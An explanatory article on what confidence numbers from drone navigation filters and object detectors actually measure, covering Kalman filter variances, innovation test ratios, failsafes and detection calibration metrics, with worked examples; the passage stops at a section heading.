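# AI confidence in drone flight: what operators and accident investigators can know, and how to read it

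## How an autonomous drone decides, and where confidence numbers come from

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies a mission with nobody at the controls, though a person usually supervises from the ground. Onboard software estimates the aircraft's position by combining sensor readings, searches the camera images for obstacles, chooses the next manoeuvre and drives the motors. Several of these steps produce a number that people loosely call the drone's confidence. These numbers measure different things in different units, and on some scales a high value indicates a problem.

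Much of the confusion arises because people use "confidence" for four different questions: where the drone is, what an object is, what the drone should do next, and whether the mission will succeed. A confidence number for one of these questions may carry no information about the others.

A single parcel delivery flight raises all four. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs about 78 pounds (35 kg) and carries up to five pounds. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assessed deliveries around Detroit in its *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026), which describes the usual flight. The drone follows a predefined route at roughly 180 to 377 feet, descends at the customer's address, drops the package from about 13 feet (4 metres) and climbs vertically away. Amazon's planning software sets the path before takeoff, according to the FAA's draft assessment. Whether the garden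 is clear can't be determined until the drone arrives.

Amazon does not publish the MK30's code. An autonomous drone's inner workings are easier to follow in open-source systems such as the PX4 autopilot, though the MK30 may differ from them in detail.

### Where is the drone?

A descending drone estimates its position from several imperfect sensors. An inertial measurement unit senses acceleration and rotation many times a second, but the position calculated from these measurements drifts. A satellite receiver does not drift in that way, but buildings and interference can make its readings jump. A barometer gives height, but air from the rotors can disturb it. The navigation filter combines these readings into one estimate of position, speed and attitude (how the aircraft is tilted and pointed).

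PX4 uses an extended Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the drone's next position and motion from inertial data. When another sensor delivers a reading, the filter subtracts the predicted value from it to get a difference called the innovation. If the innovation is within a set limit, the filter adjusts its estimate towards the reading. Otherwise, it rejects the reading. This check determines which sensor readings the filter uses, and the log records a pass/fail flag for each sensor and a test ratio, which is the innovation relative to its limit.

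The filter also computes a *variance* for each quantity it estimates. Variance is the expected squared error, so a position's variance is in square metres, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in metres. PX4's documentation gives 0.8 m as a typical standard deviation of horizontal error for a standard satellite receiver, or a variance of 0.64 m². By default, the filter starts using satellite data only if the receiver reports a standard deviation below 3 m. Nothing on board measures the true error. These figures are calculated from assumptions about sensor noise, so wrong assumptions produce a wrong variance.

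### What is that object?

Amazon says its MK30 drone hovers before releasing a package and uses cameras and radar to check that the area is free of people, pets, vehicles and other obstacles. If a parked car blocks the spot, the company says, the drone looks for another nearby. The most important software component here is the detector, a model that finds objects in an image and returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each.

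A *score* is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a model attaches to an output. A detector might return one box labelled "dog" at 0.8 and another at 0.4. The scores rank the boxes, but they don't show how often boxes with those scores contain a dog.

A *probability* describes how often something is true in comparable cases. If the probability that a box in an image contains a dog is 0.8, about 80 of every 100 comparable boxes contain one. A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match outcomes, so that about 80% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 are correct. Engineers can check calibration only on many images whose contents they already know, and the result holds for gardens and lighting like those in the test.

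*See&Say* (Ghazanfari and Wei, 2026) presents a system that judges drop zones for delivery drones and tests it on video from three residential scenes in Fairfax, Virginia. Its detector, DINO-X, takes a written list of object classes and marks the pixels where it finds them. The system counts a pixel as hazardous when its value reaches 0.5, so later steps treat a pixel at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99.

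DINO-X's accuracy depended heavily on the list of classes it was given. With ten classes, mostly people and road vehicles, it judged the safety of the drop pad correctly 48% of the time. With a list of everything present in the scenes it reached 92%, but a drone arriving over an unfamiliar garden has no such list. Measured by pixel, the ten-class detector marked only about 8% of the hazardous area on average, although 99.7% of the area it did mark was hazardous. The test was small, with 24 short batches of frames, but the problem is general, because a detector's confidence in the objects it finds is no guide to the objects it misses.

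A detection can be uncertain for two different reasons. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise in the data. At dusk, an image of a grey cat on grey paving may fit several labels equally well, and more training will not make that image clearer. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned. A detector trained without pictures of trampolines may give a trampoline the wrong label or none, and adding such pictures to the training data would help.

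A single confidence score does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible. It adds "meta-uncertainties", which include doubt about whether the system's own models of uncertainty suit the task.

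### What should the drone do next?

The planner uses the position estimate and the detections to choose an action. Over a garden, it can release the package, wait, move to another spot or leave.

Ghazanfari and Wei's system lays a grid of circles over the image as candidate drop zones. For each circle it computes a "safe ratio", the share of pixels not marked as hazardous, and the circle passes if the ratio reaches a threshold such as 0.95. The ratio measures area, not the probability of a safe drop, so a circle at 0.96 can pass even if the other 4% of its pixels show a dog. For the main drop pad, a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, returns a yes or no without a number.

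Conlon and colleagues used a different kind of planner on their simulated drone. It generates many random sequences of actions, and a learned model of the surroundings predicts where each would lead. A reward function written by the designers then scores each predicted path. The drone carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again when new sensor data arrive. The reward ranks the options, but its size depends on how the designers scaled it. An operator can't tell from the ranking alone whether the chosen action is safe or only the least bad option.

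The flight controller comes after the planner. In PX4, the position controller compares the target position with the estimated one and outputs the tilt and thrust that should close the gap. A mixer then converts these into commands for the individual motors. Neither step produces a measure of certainty. If the position estimate is two metres off, the controller will fly the drone quite precisely to a point two metres from the target.

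### Will the mission succeed?

Success depends on every earlier stage, as well as on wind, battery charge and obstacles the sensors have not yet detected. A system's estimate of its own chances of success is called competency self-assessment. In Conlon and colleagues' version, the software assesses whether the drone can meet or exceed outcomes the user has specified. They evaluated it in a simulated surveillance mission with several targets and varying weather, so the results are evidence about the method, not about drones now in service.

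Operators also settle part of this question before a flight, without an estimate from the aircraft. Amazon, for example, uses a weather service to decide whether to offer drone delivery at all.

### A wire above the garden

The four answers can differ completely. Suppose a delivery drone has a receiver with real-time kinematic correction, in which a ground station at a known point supplies corrections that cut the satellite positioning error to a few centimetres. The drone hovers over a lawn, beneath a thin cable strung between two houses.

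Suppose a drone is flying beneath a cable. Its navigation filter gives a standard deviation of 3 cm for its position, and the estimate is that good. The cable is only a pixel or two wide in the camera image, and the detector misses it. Because the detector scores only what it finds, it doesn't produce even a low score for the cable. The planner receives an empty list of obstacles and ranks a vertical climb first. An estimate of mission success that relies on the same list is high. The drone climbs and hits the cable, although its position estimate is still correct to within centimetres.

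Amazon says the MK30 can detect obstacles such as clotheslines during the delivery descent. But an MK30 hit a thin fibre-optic cable while climbing from a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, on 20 November 2026, according to Javed in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. Javed does not say what the drone's sensors registered.

A better position sensor would not have helped in this example, because an accurate position keeps a drone away from a wire only if the wire is on its map.

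### Fixed rules and warning lights

Many flight functions follow fixed rules and involve no estimate of confidence. When a measured value passes a limit, the drone takes a set action, such as returning home when its battery is low. Amazon lists sudden high winds and a cell tower outage among the events that may trigger a precautionary landing of the MK30. An investigator who looks for the confidence behind such an action may find that the drone never estimated any and only compared a reading with a limit.

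Some rules do take a confidence number as input. *EKF Failsafe*, a page in the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, describes a rule that guards against bad position estimates. The software compares readings from several sensors and produces one value each for compass, position and velocity. If any two of these values stay above a threshold for one second, the failsafe triggers. A light flashes, an alarm sounds and the words "EKF variance" appear on the ground station's display. In flight modes that need satellite positioning, the drone also starts to land by default.

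ArduPilot calls these values variances and describes them as the filter's confidence in its estimates. They run from 0 to 1, where 0 means very trustworthy, so a higher value means less confidence. Despite their name, they are not variances in square metres.

The warning light is even less like a probability. With the threshold at 0.8, two values of 0.81 that last a second set off the same alarm as two values of 1.0, while 0.79 on all three sets off nothing. Users can change the threshold, and ArduPilot's manual suggests settings as low as 0.6 for a faster response, though aggressive manoeuvres may then force a landing. Settings between 0.8 and 1.0 make false alarms rarer, but a drone with a bad compass will fly further off course before it lands. Setting the threshold to 0 turns the failsafe off. Changing the threshold doesn't affect the accuracy of the position estimate, so an unlit warning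 light is weak evidence that the estimate is good until the reader knows the setting. To attach a probability to the light, someone would have to count, over many flights, how often the position was wrong when the light came on and when it stayed off.

### The operator and the investigator

The people who need these numbers fall into two groups, and they work under very different conditions.

The operator has only seconds to act and works from a screen. Axios' *Amazon's drone delivery service lands in Metro Detroit* (2026) reports that Amazon employees with FAA certification monitor each flight from launch to landing. Their display resembles a map with lines and arrows that track the drone, and Amazon says there is no live video feed. The operator therefore cannot look for a wire, and the drone's own navigation system can make the landing decision. Training may also be short. Conlon and colleagues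 note that soldiers need only ten days of it to operate the Raven, a small military drone, and warn that operators of such drones may have a limited grasp of how the aircraft behave in poor weather. A confidence number is useful to an operator if it arrives in time and bears on something the operator can still do, such as stopping a descent.

An accident investigator has months, a flight log and knowledge of the outcome. PX4 writes the filter's estimates, variances, innovations and pass/fail flags to a memory card during flight, and the investigator can compare them with one another and with a witness's video. But the log has gaps. PX4 checks the satellite receiver partly by calculating how far the satellite position drifts while the drone stands still, but it does not log the result. Drones that run several navigation filters at once to protect against faulty sensors do not support recording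 the data needed to replay the filter after the flight.

Knowing the outcome helps an investigator find the relevant second in the log, but it can also distort how they read the numbers. Suppose a calibrated model labelled a garden "clear" at 0.9 and the garden was not clear. About one in ten such labels should be wrong, and this may have been one of them. The accident does not show that the score was faulty, and the operator who saw 0.9 could not have known whether this label was one of the wrong ones. To judge the score, the investigator needs records of the other flights on which the same model gave 0.9, including those that ended without incident.

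## Confidence in position: variances and test ratios from the navigation filter

The navigation filter's variance and test ratio both depend on noise levels that engineers assumed before the flight, so a drone can be tens of metres from its estimated position while both numbers look normal.

### Predicting and correcting

ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* describes the filter's cycle step by step. ArduPilot has since removed that version of the filter, but its successors, including the current EKF3, build on it.

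The cycle starts with the inertial measurement unit. The filter adds up the measured rotation rates to get the drone's attitude, which it uses to convert the measured accelerations into north, east and down components. It corrects these for gravity, adds them up to get velocity, and then adds up the velocities to get position. Sensor errors add up too, so within a few seconds the predicted velocity and position are too far off to use unless another sensor corrects them.

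The filter tracks this growing error in a table called the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each estimated quantity, and the other entries describe how errors in different quantities are related. Each prediction raises the variances by an amount that depends on the assumed noise of the gyroscopes and accelerometers.

When a measurement arrives from another sensor, such as a GPS position, the filter calculates the innovation (the difference between the measured and predicted values) and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. Suppose the predicted position has a variance of 0.36 m² along one axis and the GPS reading has an assumed variance of 0.64 m². The filter moves the estimate by 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64), or 36%, of the innovation. If the GPS reading is 2 m from the predicted position along that axis, the estimate moves 0.72 m.

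The correction also lowers the variance, in this case from 0.36 to about 0.23 m². The size of the reduction depends only on the two variances, so a reading that is 2 m off lowers the variance by exactly as much as a perfect one. The filter's stated uncertainty can therefore shrink while its error grows.

The navigation filter also uses GPS position to correct its estimates of velocity, attitude and gyroscope offsets, because errors in those quantities cause errors in position. One bad sensor can therefore disturb estimates of quantities it does not measure.

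### The innovation test

Before using a reading, the filter checks whether the innovation is small enough to be plausible. It compares the innovation with its expected variance, S, which is the variance of the prediction plus the assumed variance of the sensor. In the example above, S is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 m².

The test also needs a gate, which is the number of standard deviations the filter will tolerate. The test ratio is then:

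test ratio = innovation² / (gate² × S)

With a gate of 5 and S of 1 m², the filter accepts disagreements of up to 5 m. If a higher noise assumption raises S to 4 m², the limit doubles to 10 m.

| GPS disagreement | S | Test ratio | Square root of the ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 m² | 0.64 | 0.8 | Accepted |
| 6 m | 1 m² | 1.44 | 1.2 | Rejected |
| 6 m | 4 m² | 0.36 | 0.6 | Accepted |

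A test ratio means little without the drone's parameter settings. The last two rows have the same 6 m disagreement and differ only in the assumed noise. With the smaller assumption the filter rejects the reading, but with the larger one it accepts it, at a lower ratio than the 4 m disagreement. The gate matters as much, since with a gate of 3 and S of 1 m², the 4 m disagreement would give a ratio of 1.78 and the filter would reject it.

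In *An Equivariant Approach to Robust State Estimation for the ArduPilot Autopilot System*, Fornasier, Ge and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative to ArduPilot's filter and criticise accept-or-reject tests of this kind as very sensitive to tuning. For example, ArduPilot recommends widening the gate if the ratio for GPS velocity goes above 1 while GPS is good. A wider gate lowers every later ratio, whether or not the position estimate has improved.

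A filter can also respond to a ratio above 1 by limiting the reading's effect instead of rejecting it. In ArduPilot, setting EK3_GLITCH_RAD to 0 makes the filter clip an excessive GPS innovation to the limit, so the position estimate still moves towards the bad reading, but by less than it would without clipping.

### What PX4 and ArduPilot record

Alongside the variances, PX4 publishes a horizontal accuracy figure, which PX4's *EstimatorStatus (UORB message)* defines as one standard deviation in metres.

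The accuracy figure is relative to the filter's origin, the point from which the filter measures local position. PX4 normally sets this origin from the first satellite positions it uses. According to PX4's documentation, the software cannot automatically detect faulty satellite data at startup because it has nothing to compare the data with. A drone that starts with a false position can therefore report a small uncertainty around the wrong place.

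Test ratios are more confusing, because a log may hold either the squared ratio or its square root. The two are equal at 0 and 1 but differ in between. A logged value of 0.5 means the innovation has reached 71% of its limit if the log holds the squared ratio, or 50% if it holds the square root.

The documentation points to the square root for the summary values:

| Value | Software | Square or square root |
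|---|---|---|
| Variances of the estimates | PX4 | Square (m² for position) |
| Innovation variance, S | PX4 | Square (m² for position) |
| Estimated position accuracy | PX4 | Square root (m) |
| Summary test ratios | PX4 | Square root, from the definition |
| SV, SP and SH, which ArduPilot also calls variances | ArduPilot | Square root, from the definition |

"From the definition" means that PX4 and ArduPilot describe the value as an innovation relative to its limit, without giving a formula. An investigator can work out whether the test ratio in a PX4 log is squared, because PX4 also records the innovations and their variances. Suppose the gate is 5, the innovation is 2 m and the innovation variance S is 1 m². The logged ratio will be 0.16 if it is squared and 0.4 if it is not.

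The check works best on a steady part of the flight. PX4 smooths the ratios in its EstimatorStatus message, so a single bad reading may barely show even if the filter rejected it. For a horizontal innovation, the message includes only the largest component, while ArduPilot's older documentation describes a combined value. If a GPS position is off by 4 m north and 4 m east, the largest component is 4 m and the combined error is 5.7 m.

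ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* lists the test ratios in the log as SV for GPS velocity, SP for GPS position, SH for barometric height and SM for the magnetometer (compass). The filter rejects a measurement when its ratio is above 1. Values under 0.3 are typical in flight with good sensors. If the gate is 5 and the logged value is a square root, 0.3 corresponds to an innovation of 1.5 standard deviations. This guidance is for EKF2, the predecessor of EKF3.

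Under PX4's looser guidance, ratios stay below 0.5 in normal operation, apart from occasional spikes. A log with ratios around 0.4 would be unusual by ArduPilot's description but normal by PX4's.

#### Flags

Ratios show how large a disagreement was. Flags show what the software did about it, or which condition it detected. PX4's *EstimatorStatusFlags* includes:

- `reject_hor_pos`, which means that the filter rejected a horizontal position reading;
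- `fs_bad_hdg`, which means that a heading correction ran into a numerical error;
- `cs_baro_fault`, which means that the software has declared the barometer faulty and stopped using it;
- `cs_inertial_dead_reckoning`, which means that no measurement is limiting the drift in horizontal velocity.

A rejection flag records a disagreement between a sensor and the filter's prediction, but it does not identify which is wrong. Numerical errors can also change the variance. If PX4's calculations would produce a negative variance, which is impossible, the software skips the correction and resets part of the covariance matrix. A sudden change in variance at that moment results from the reset and is not evidence about the sensors.

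Field names change between firmware versions. For example, PX4 version 1.15 has a summary ratio for the magnetometer, while the current version has one for heading instead. The investigator therefore needs the documentation for the firmware that was on the drone.

#### Ground-station messages and warnings

MAVLink is the message format that many drones use to communicate with ground stations. Its ESTIMATOR_STATUS message carries test ratios, estimated accuracies and flags. *Common.Message.EstimatorStatus*, in XMAVLink, a code library that reproduces the message definitions, gives the ratio as the size of the innovation divided by the threshold, which is again the square root. It recommends notifying the user when the ratio is above 1.0, and says notification is optional between 0.5 and 1.0.

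With a threshold of 0.8, ArduPilot's failsafe can trigger a landing while the filter is still accepting every sensor. In a real flight log published by ArduPilot, interference, probably from a nearby radio tower, corrupted GPS position and velocity, and the drone switched to landing soon after the variances for both passed 0.8. Operators can watch these variances live in Mission Planner, a ground-station program, by clicking the "EKF" label.

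The flags can show a failure that the ratios do not. *EstimatorStatus*, a Robot Operating System (ROS) definition, lists twelve MAVLink flags, with separate ones for relative and absolute horizontal position. In *Question about the EKF's flags*, an ArduPilot forum user describes simulating a GPS failure. None of the displayed "variances" changed, but the flags for horizontal velocity and absolute horizontal position switched off and the failsafe activated. This is one user's account of a simulation, but it fits the way the test works, because a sensor that sends nothing produces no new innovation to raise the ratio.

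### Checking the variance against a reference

Testing the variance requires a second record of the drone's path that is much more accurate than the filter. A satellite receiver with real-time kinematic correction can supply one, provided the filter does not use the same receiver. Engineers then calculate the normalised error for each moment:

normalised error squared = (estimated position − reference position)² / variance

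The squared error divided by the filter's variance averages about 1 along one axis if the variance is right. For example, if the filter's standard deviation is 0.5 m, its variance is 0.25 m², and an error of 1.5 m against the reference gives 2.25 / 0.25 = 9. A single value of 9 could be chance, but an average of 9 over many flights would mean that the typical error is three times what the filter reports. An average far below 1 would mean that the filter overstates its uncertainty.

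When the calculation covers several quantities at once, it uses the whole covariance matrix, and the expected average equals the number of quantities, such as 2 for north and east together. Errors a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same, so a thousand log entries from one flight provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

A related test, which needs no reference, divides each squared innovation by S. The average should also be about 1 along one axis. The innovations should scatter around zero, and a long run with the same sign suggests an offset that the filter has not corrected. But because this test compares the sensors with the filter's predictions, it can pass while the position is wrong if both share an error.

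Fornasier and colleagues come close to a measured case, though they do not report normalised errors. They simulated a stationary drone whose true heading was about 7° from the filter's initial value, and compared ArduPilot's EKF3 with their own filter. A stationary drone's GPS positions contain little information about its heading, but EKF3 treated them as informative, and its heading estimate wandered. Their own filter's heading error stayed constant, and the filter did not draw on information that the readings lacked. The experiment shows a mechanism for false certainty in EKF3 but does not measure how much too small its variance became. The researchers also had an interest in the comparison, because they designed the competing filter.

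Commercial equipment has a similar problem. NovAtel, which makes satellite receivers, warns that the standard deviation from its inertial filter can look optimistic when satellite positioning is in a low-accuracy mode. The filter smooths out short-term noise, but the overall position error still depends on the accuracy of the satellite fix. NovAtel advises users who need absolute accuracy to also monitor the receiver's own position messages.

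### How a wrong position passes the test

#### Wrong noise settings

If the assumed GPS noise is too small, the filter follows every fluctuation in the GPS data. A value that is too large leaves errors in the inertial data uncorrected, so the estimated position wanders. ArduPilot suggests choosing the value from the innovations (the differences between measured and predicted positions) in a flight without manoeuvres. If they stay within about 0.5 m, 0.5 m is a good starting point. The setting then reflects the conditions of that one flight, but GPS may be much noisier next to a tall building.

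Changing the filter's settings to fix one fault can hide another. When vibration makes the height estimate drift from the sensor readings, the PX4 documentation recommends better mounting first. It also suggests doubling the gate of the main height sensor and raising the assumed accelerometer noise, but warns that both changes make the filter more sensitive to errors in barometric pressure and GPS vertical velocity.

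#### Sensors that are wrong together

Agreement between sensors is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. GPS position and GPS velocity usually come from the same receiver, so the same false signal can corrupt both. Height sensors can depend on each other too. PX4 uses satellite height, when available, to estimate the barometer's slow drift. If the satellite height drifts, the filter may attribute the difference to barometer drift and correct the barometer to match, so that the two agree on a wrong height.

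Inertial data feed every prediction, so bad inertial data can enlarge all the innovations at once. Fornasier and colleagues tested this with the log of a real quadcopter with one faulty and one healthy inertial unit. With the faulty unit, EKF3 estimated position poorly unless they changed the filter's noise settings. According to PX4, vibration near the sensor's sampling frequency can corrupt inertial data without showing in the logged vibration measures. The corruption may appear only in the innovations, where it can make several good sensors look faulty.

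Backup filters help if they use different sensors. PX4 can run several filters at once with different inertial units and magnetometers, but it uses data from only one satellite receiver at a time. Agreement among those filters therefore doesn't show that the receiver is accurate.

Switching to a backup filter can also make matters worse. *EKF Velocity and POS error > EKF Lane switch > Scary in-flight AHRS error*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, quotes a diagnosis by priseborough, whose early work was the basis for ArduPilot's filter. A GPS glitch had made the autopilot switch to a second filter whose gyroscope had developed a large offset before takeoff. He wrote that the ground station should have warned the user that the backup was unhealthy.

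#### Slow GPS spoofing

Spoofing means transmitting false satellite signals to make a receiver calculate the wrong position. A sudden 50 m jump in position would fail the innovation test, but a slow drift may pass because each accepted reading moves the estimate that the filter compares with the next reading.

Suppose a false position drifts by 0.2 m every second and the filter receives one reading a second. If the filter corrects its estimate by 36% of each innovation, the innovation settles at about 0.56 m. With a gate of 5 and S of 1 m², the square root of the test ratio is about 0.11, well within the range given as normal for both autopilots. After five minutes the false position is 60 m off, and a drone trying to hover would have moved 60 m over the ground to compensate. This calculation uses a simplified filter rather than measurements from an attack, but it shows why a low ratio cannot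 rule out spoofing.

PX4's status message has flags for spoofed and jammed signals. PX4's satellite drift check works only when the drone is stationary, so it would not catch a drift that begins in flight.

#### Rejecting the sensor that was right

If the filter rejects every position reading, the filter's variance grows. This widens the test's limit, so the filter may accept the readings again. This safeguard can fail when a sensor giving wrong readings keeps passing the test.

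Suppose a drone receives positions from GPS and from a camera system. GPS is 8 m off and the filter has followed it, while the camera system is correct. Each GPS reading passes the filter's test and lowers the variance, which keeps S small. With a gate of 5 and S of 1 m², the camera's 8 m innovation gives a ratio of 2.56, and the filter rejects it. The log then contains a small variance, a low GPS ratio and a high camera ratio, so the camera appears faulty although GPS caused the error.

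PX4 uses a range finder to measure distance to the ground. After five seconds of inconsistent range finder data, the filter resets its height to match the range finder if that is the active height source, but declares the range finder faulty if other height sources are active. Neither the reset nor the fault proves which height was correct.

### Reading a spike, a plateau and a reset

A test ratio that spikes above 1 usually means that the filter rejected some readings. Seeing which ratios rose together helps identify the cause. In one PX4 example, the GPS velocity ratio passed 1 while the receiver's own reported speed error also rose, which points to GPS. The drone drifted away from its holding position until the pilot corrected it. A velocity ratio that climbs as soon as the drone starts moving suggests a wrong heading. Magnetometer spikes that coincide with increases in throttle suggest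 electrical interference. If the position, velocity and height ratios all spike, the inertial data are the first thing to check.

**A plateau** in the innovations can mean that the data stopped. In a PX4 simulation, the receiver lost its satellite fix at 73 seconds and the GPS innovations went flat. After ten seconds without GPS, the filter switched to holding the last known position, and the position innovations began to change again even though GPS had not returned. Investigators can distinguish this from a recovery by checking the flags and the receiver's own data. A test ratio that stays above 1 means instead that the sensor is still reporting but the filter keeps rejecting its data. A flat variance may have reached PX4's upper limit.

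**A reset** often follows a long period of rejection. The filter replaces its own position with the one from GPS, usually after about seven seconds according to ArduPilot's manual. In the simulation by Fornasier and colleagues, EKF3 jumped after ten seconds to a GPS position that had shifted. The test ratio drops after such a jump because the estimate now matches GPS, so a reset to a false position looks like a recovery. ArduPilot's EKF2 log records the jump in metres north (OFN) and east (OFE), and PX4 counts resets in its status message. A sideways leap in the track at that moment shows a change in the estimate, so the investigator needs evidence from outside the filter, such as video or a ground radar track, to find out where the drone was.

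## Confidence in what the camera sees: detection scores and their calibration

A detector usually has only the image to work from, whereas a navigation filter can compare its estimate with a second sensor. The same network that draws a box around an object also produces the confidence score beside it. An operator who sees "person 0.80" on the screen will probably read it as an 80% chance that someone is there. Whether that is right depends on how the software calculated the score and what its engineers counted as a correct detection.

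### From raw output to a number on the screen

A detector's network examines thousands of positions in an image. At each one, it proposes a box and outputs a raw number, called a *logit*, for every class of object it was trained to detect. A logit can take any positive or negative value. Training raises it for proposals that match an object in the labelled pictures and lowers it for the rest.

The software then squeezes the raw number into the range from 0 to 1, usually with the sigmoid function:

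score = 1 / (1 + e^(−raw number))

The sigmoid formula turns a detector's raw number of 0 into a score of 0.5, 1.39 into 0.80 and −3.89 into 0.02. Some detectors instead use softmax, which makes the scores for all classes, including "background", add up to 1. Both formulas produce numbers that look like probabilities, but neither ensures that they match how often the detector is right.

The detector usually draws several overlapping boxes around one person, so the next step removes duplicates. In the most common method, non-maximum suppression, the software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If three boxes on one hiker score 0.80, 0.74 and 0.35, the software keeps only the first. It may also delete a second hiker's box as a duplicate if the two hikers stand close together.

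Removing duplicates can also change the calibration. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) compares the scores of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, before and after its final processing steps. Its scores for objects went from too low to too high for how often it was right. Engineers who measure calibration before these steps can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the scores shown on the screen.

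The last step hides every box that scores below a display threshold. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) counted 7,405 false boxes from one detector on a test set of 579 infrared drone images, about 13 per image. Half of those boxes scored about 0.005 or less, so even a low threshold hides many of them.

Average precision, the most common accuracy figure for detectors, does not account for this threshold. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, point out that average precision is highest with a threshold of 0, when the detector returns everything. A good benchmark result may therefore be based on a list of boxes that no operator would see. Anyone who finds a score in a video's metadata also needs to know which of these steps came before it.

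### Objects that never get a score

Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 restores the detection of a person whose box scored 0.2, but not of a person for whom the network proposed no usable box.

*AegisBench* (2026) tests detectors on two collections of aerial search-and-rescue photographs, HERIDAL and SARD, after degrading the images in controlled ways. In simulated low light, detectors of three different designs found nobody in either collection at any threshold. Real night images from drones gave a similar result. Where the detectors still found people, they mostly drew the boxes in the right place, so the main failure was missing people entirely.

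Detectors often miss things in good light too. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports that detection in colour images rarely finds a person who is still or partly hidden, as many lost or injured people would be. Even Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues tested, found only 77.3% of the objects in a set of everyday photographs, though about 90% of the boxes it returned were correct. An operator who looked only at the boxes would have thought the detector very reliable, because nothing showed that it had missed 22.7% of the objects.

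A delivery drone must also determine whether a patch of lawn is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) argues that ordinary detectors give no probability that a region is free, so engineers have nothing to correct. The paper tries to build such a probability from the scores of two detectors. A correction reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for regions of one fixed size, but left the error about as high as before for regions of other sizes.

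### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, engineers group the boxes from labelled test images by score. For each group they compare the average score with the share of boxes that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each group:

ECE = sum over all groups of (boxes in the group / all boxes) × |average score − share correct|

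Suppose a detector returns 400 boxes in two groups:

| Score | Boxes | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 120 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 × 0 = 0 |

If the display threshold is 0.5, the operator sees only the 100 boxes scored 0.8. Of these, 35 are wrong, although their scores imply only 20 would be. The gap between score and accuracy for the boxes the operator sees is therefore 0.15. This is four times the overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0375, which looks very good on its own.

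Low-scoring boxes can shrink the ECE much further. If the detector also returns 3,600 boxes scored 0.01, of which 36 are correct, the ECE falls to 0.00375 while the screen stays the same. Many studies count only boxes that score above 0.3, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024). The cut-off can change which method ranks best. In one comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues, a method called Cal-DETR had the lowest error at a cut-off of 0.30, but a simpler method beat it at all the other cut-offs.

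The ECE also doesn't show whether a detector is overconfident or underconfident. Engineers can see this in a calibration plot, which *Can We Trust You?* (2019) describes for driving. The plot has the score on the horizontal axis and the share of detections that are correct on the vertical axis. The detector is overconfident if the curve lies below the diagonal and underconfident if it lies above.

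Errors within a group can also cancel out. A detector might give 100 boxes a score of 0.8, half of them on nearby people and half on distant ones. If 48 of the near boxes and 32 of the distant boxes are correct, the group is right 80% of the time and its gap is zero, even though the near boxes are right 96% of the time and the distant ones only 64%. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore measures calibration by the position and size of the box as well as by its score. *Beyond Classification* (2023) reports that the difference in calibration between two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, depended on object size. Their calibration errors were similar on small objects, but FCOS was better calibrated on medium-sized ones, although both detected those equally well.

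Some researchers report the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of detections, alongside the average gap. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (2026), which presents a low-power chip for search drones, reports both for SARD, a set of aerial images taken from 15 to 75 metres up. It compares an ordinary detector with a Bayesian one, which represents uncertainty in the network itself. The two found people about equally well, but the Bayesian detector's largest gap was smaller. The paper argues that the largest gap matters in a rescue because an average can hide rare errors made with high confidence.

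Engineers use two variants of the ECE for detectors. One, the *detection expected calibration error* (D-ECE), compares the score with precision, the share of returned boxes that are correct. The worked example above is a D-ECE. People the detector misses do not affect the D-ECE, because precision covers only returned boxes.

*Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) introduced the *localisation-aware expected calibration error* (LaECE), which also accounts for how well the boxes fit. LaECE compares the score with precision multiplied by the average overlap between the correct boxes and the real objects. If the 65 correct boxes in the example overlap the real objects by 0.7 on average, the score should be 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, and the gap for boxes scored 0.8 grows from 0.15 to 0.345. LaECE is also averaged over classes, so poor calibration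 on a rare class counts as much as poor calibration on a common one.

### When a box counts as correct

All of these measures need a rule that separates correct boxes from wrong ones. The usual rule uses intersection over union, or overlap, which is the area the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. Two identical boxes have an overlap of 1, and boxes that do not touch have 0. A detection normally counts as correct if its overlap is at least 0.5.

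This rule penalizes position errors more heavily when objects are small. Suppose a distant person fills a box 4 pixels wide and 12 pixels high, and the detector places a box of the same size 2 pixels too far right and 1 pixel too low. The boxes share 2 × 11 = 22 pixels and together cover 48 + 48 − 22 = 74 pixels. The overlap is 22 / 74, or 0.30, so the detection counts as wrong, although an operator would see a box on the person. With a box of 32 by 96 pixels, the same shift leaves an overlap of 0.87.

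Other rules use distance. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) work with self-driving car detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. They accept a detection if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre. Their version of LaECE gives full credit for a perfect position, half for a box 1 metre off, and none at 2 metres or more. Changing the rule changes the calibration error even if the detector, images and scores stay the same.

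### Tiny people in infrared images

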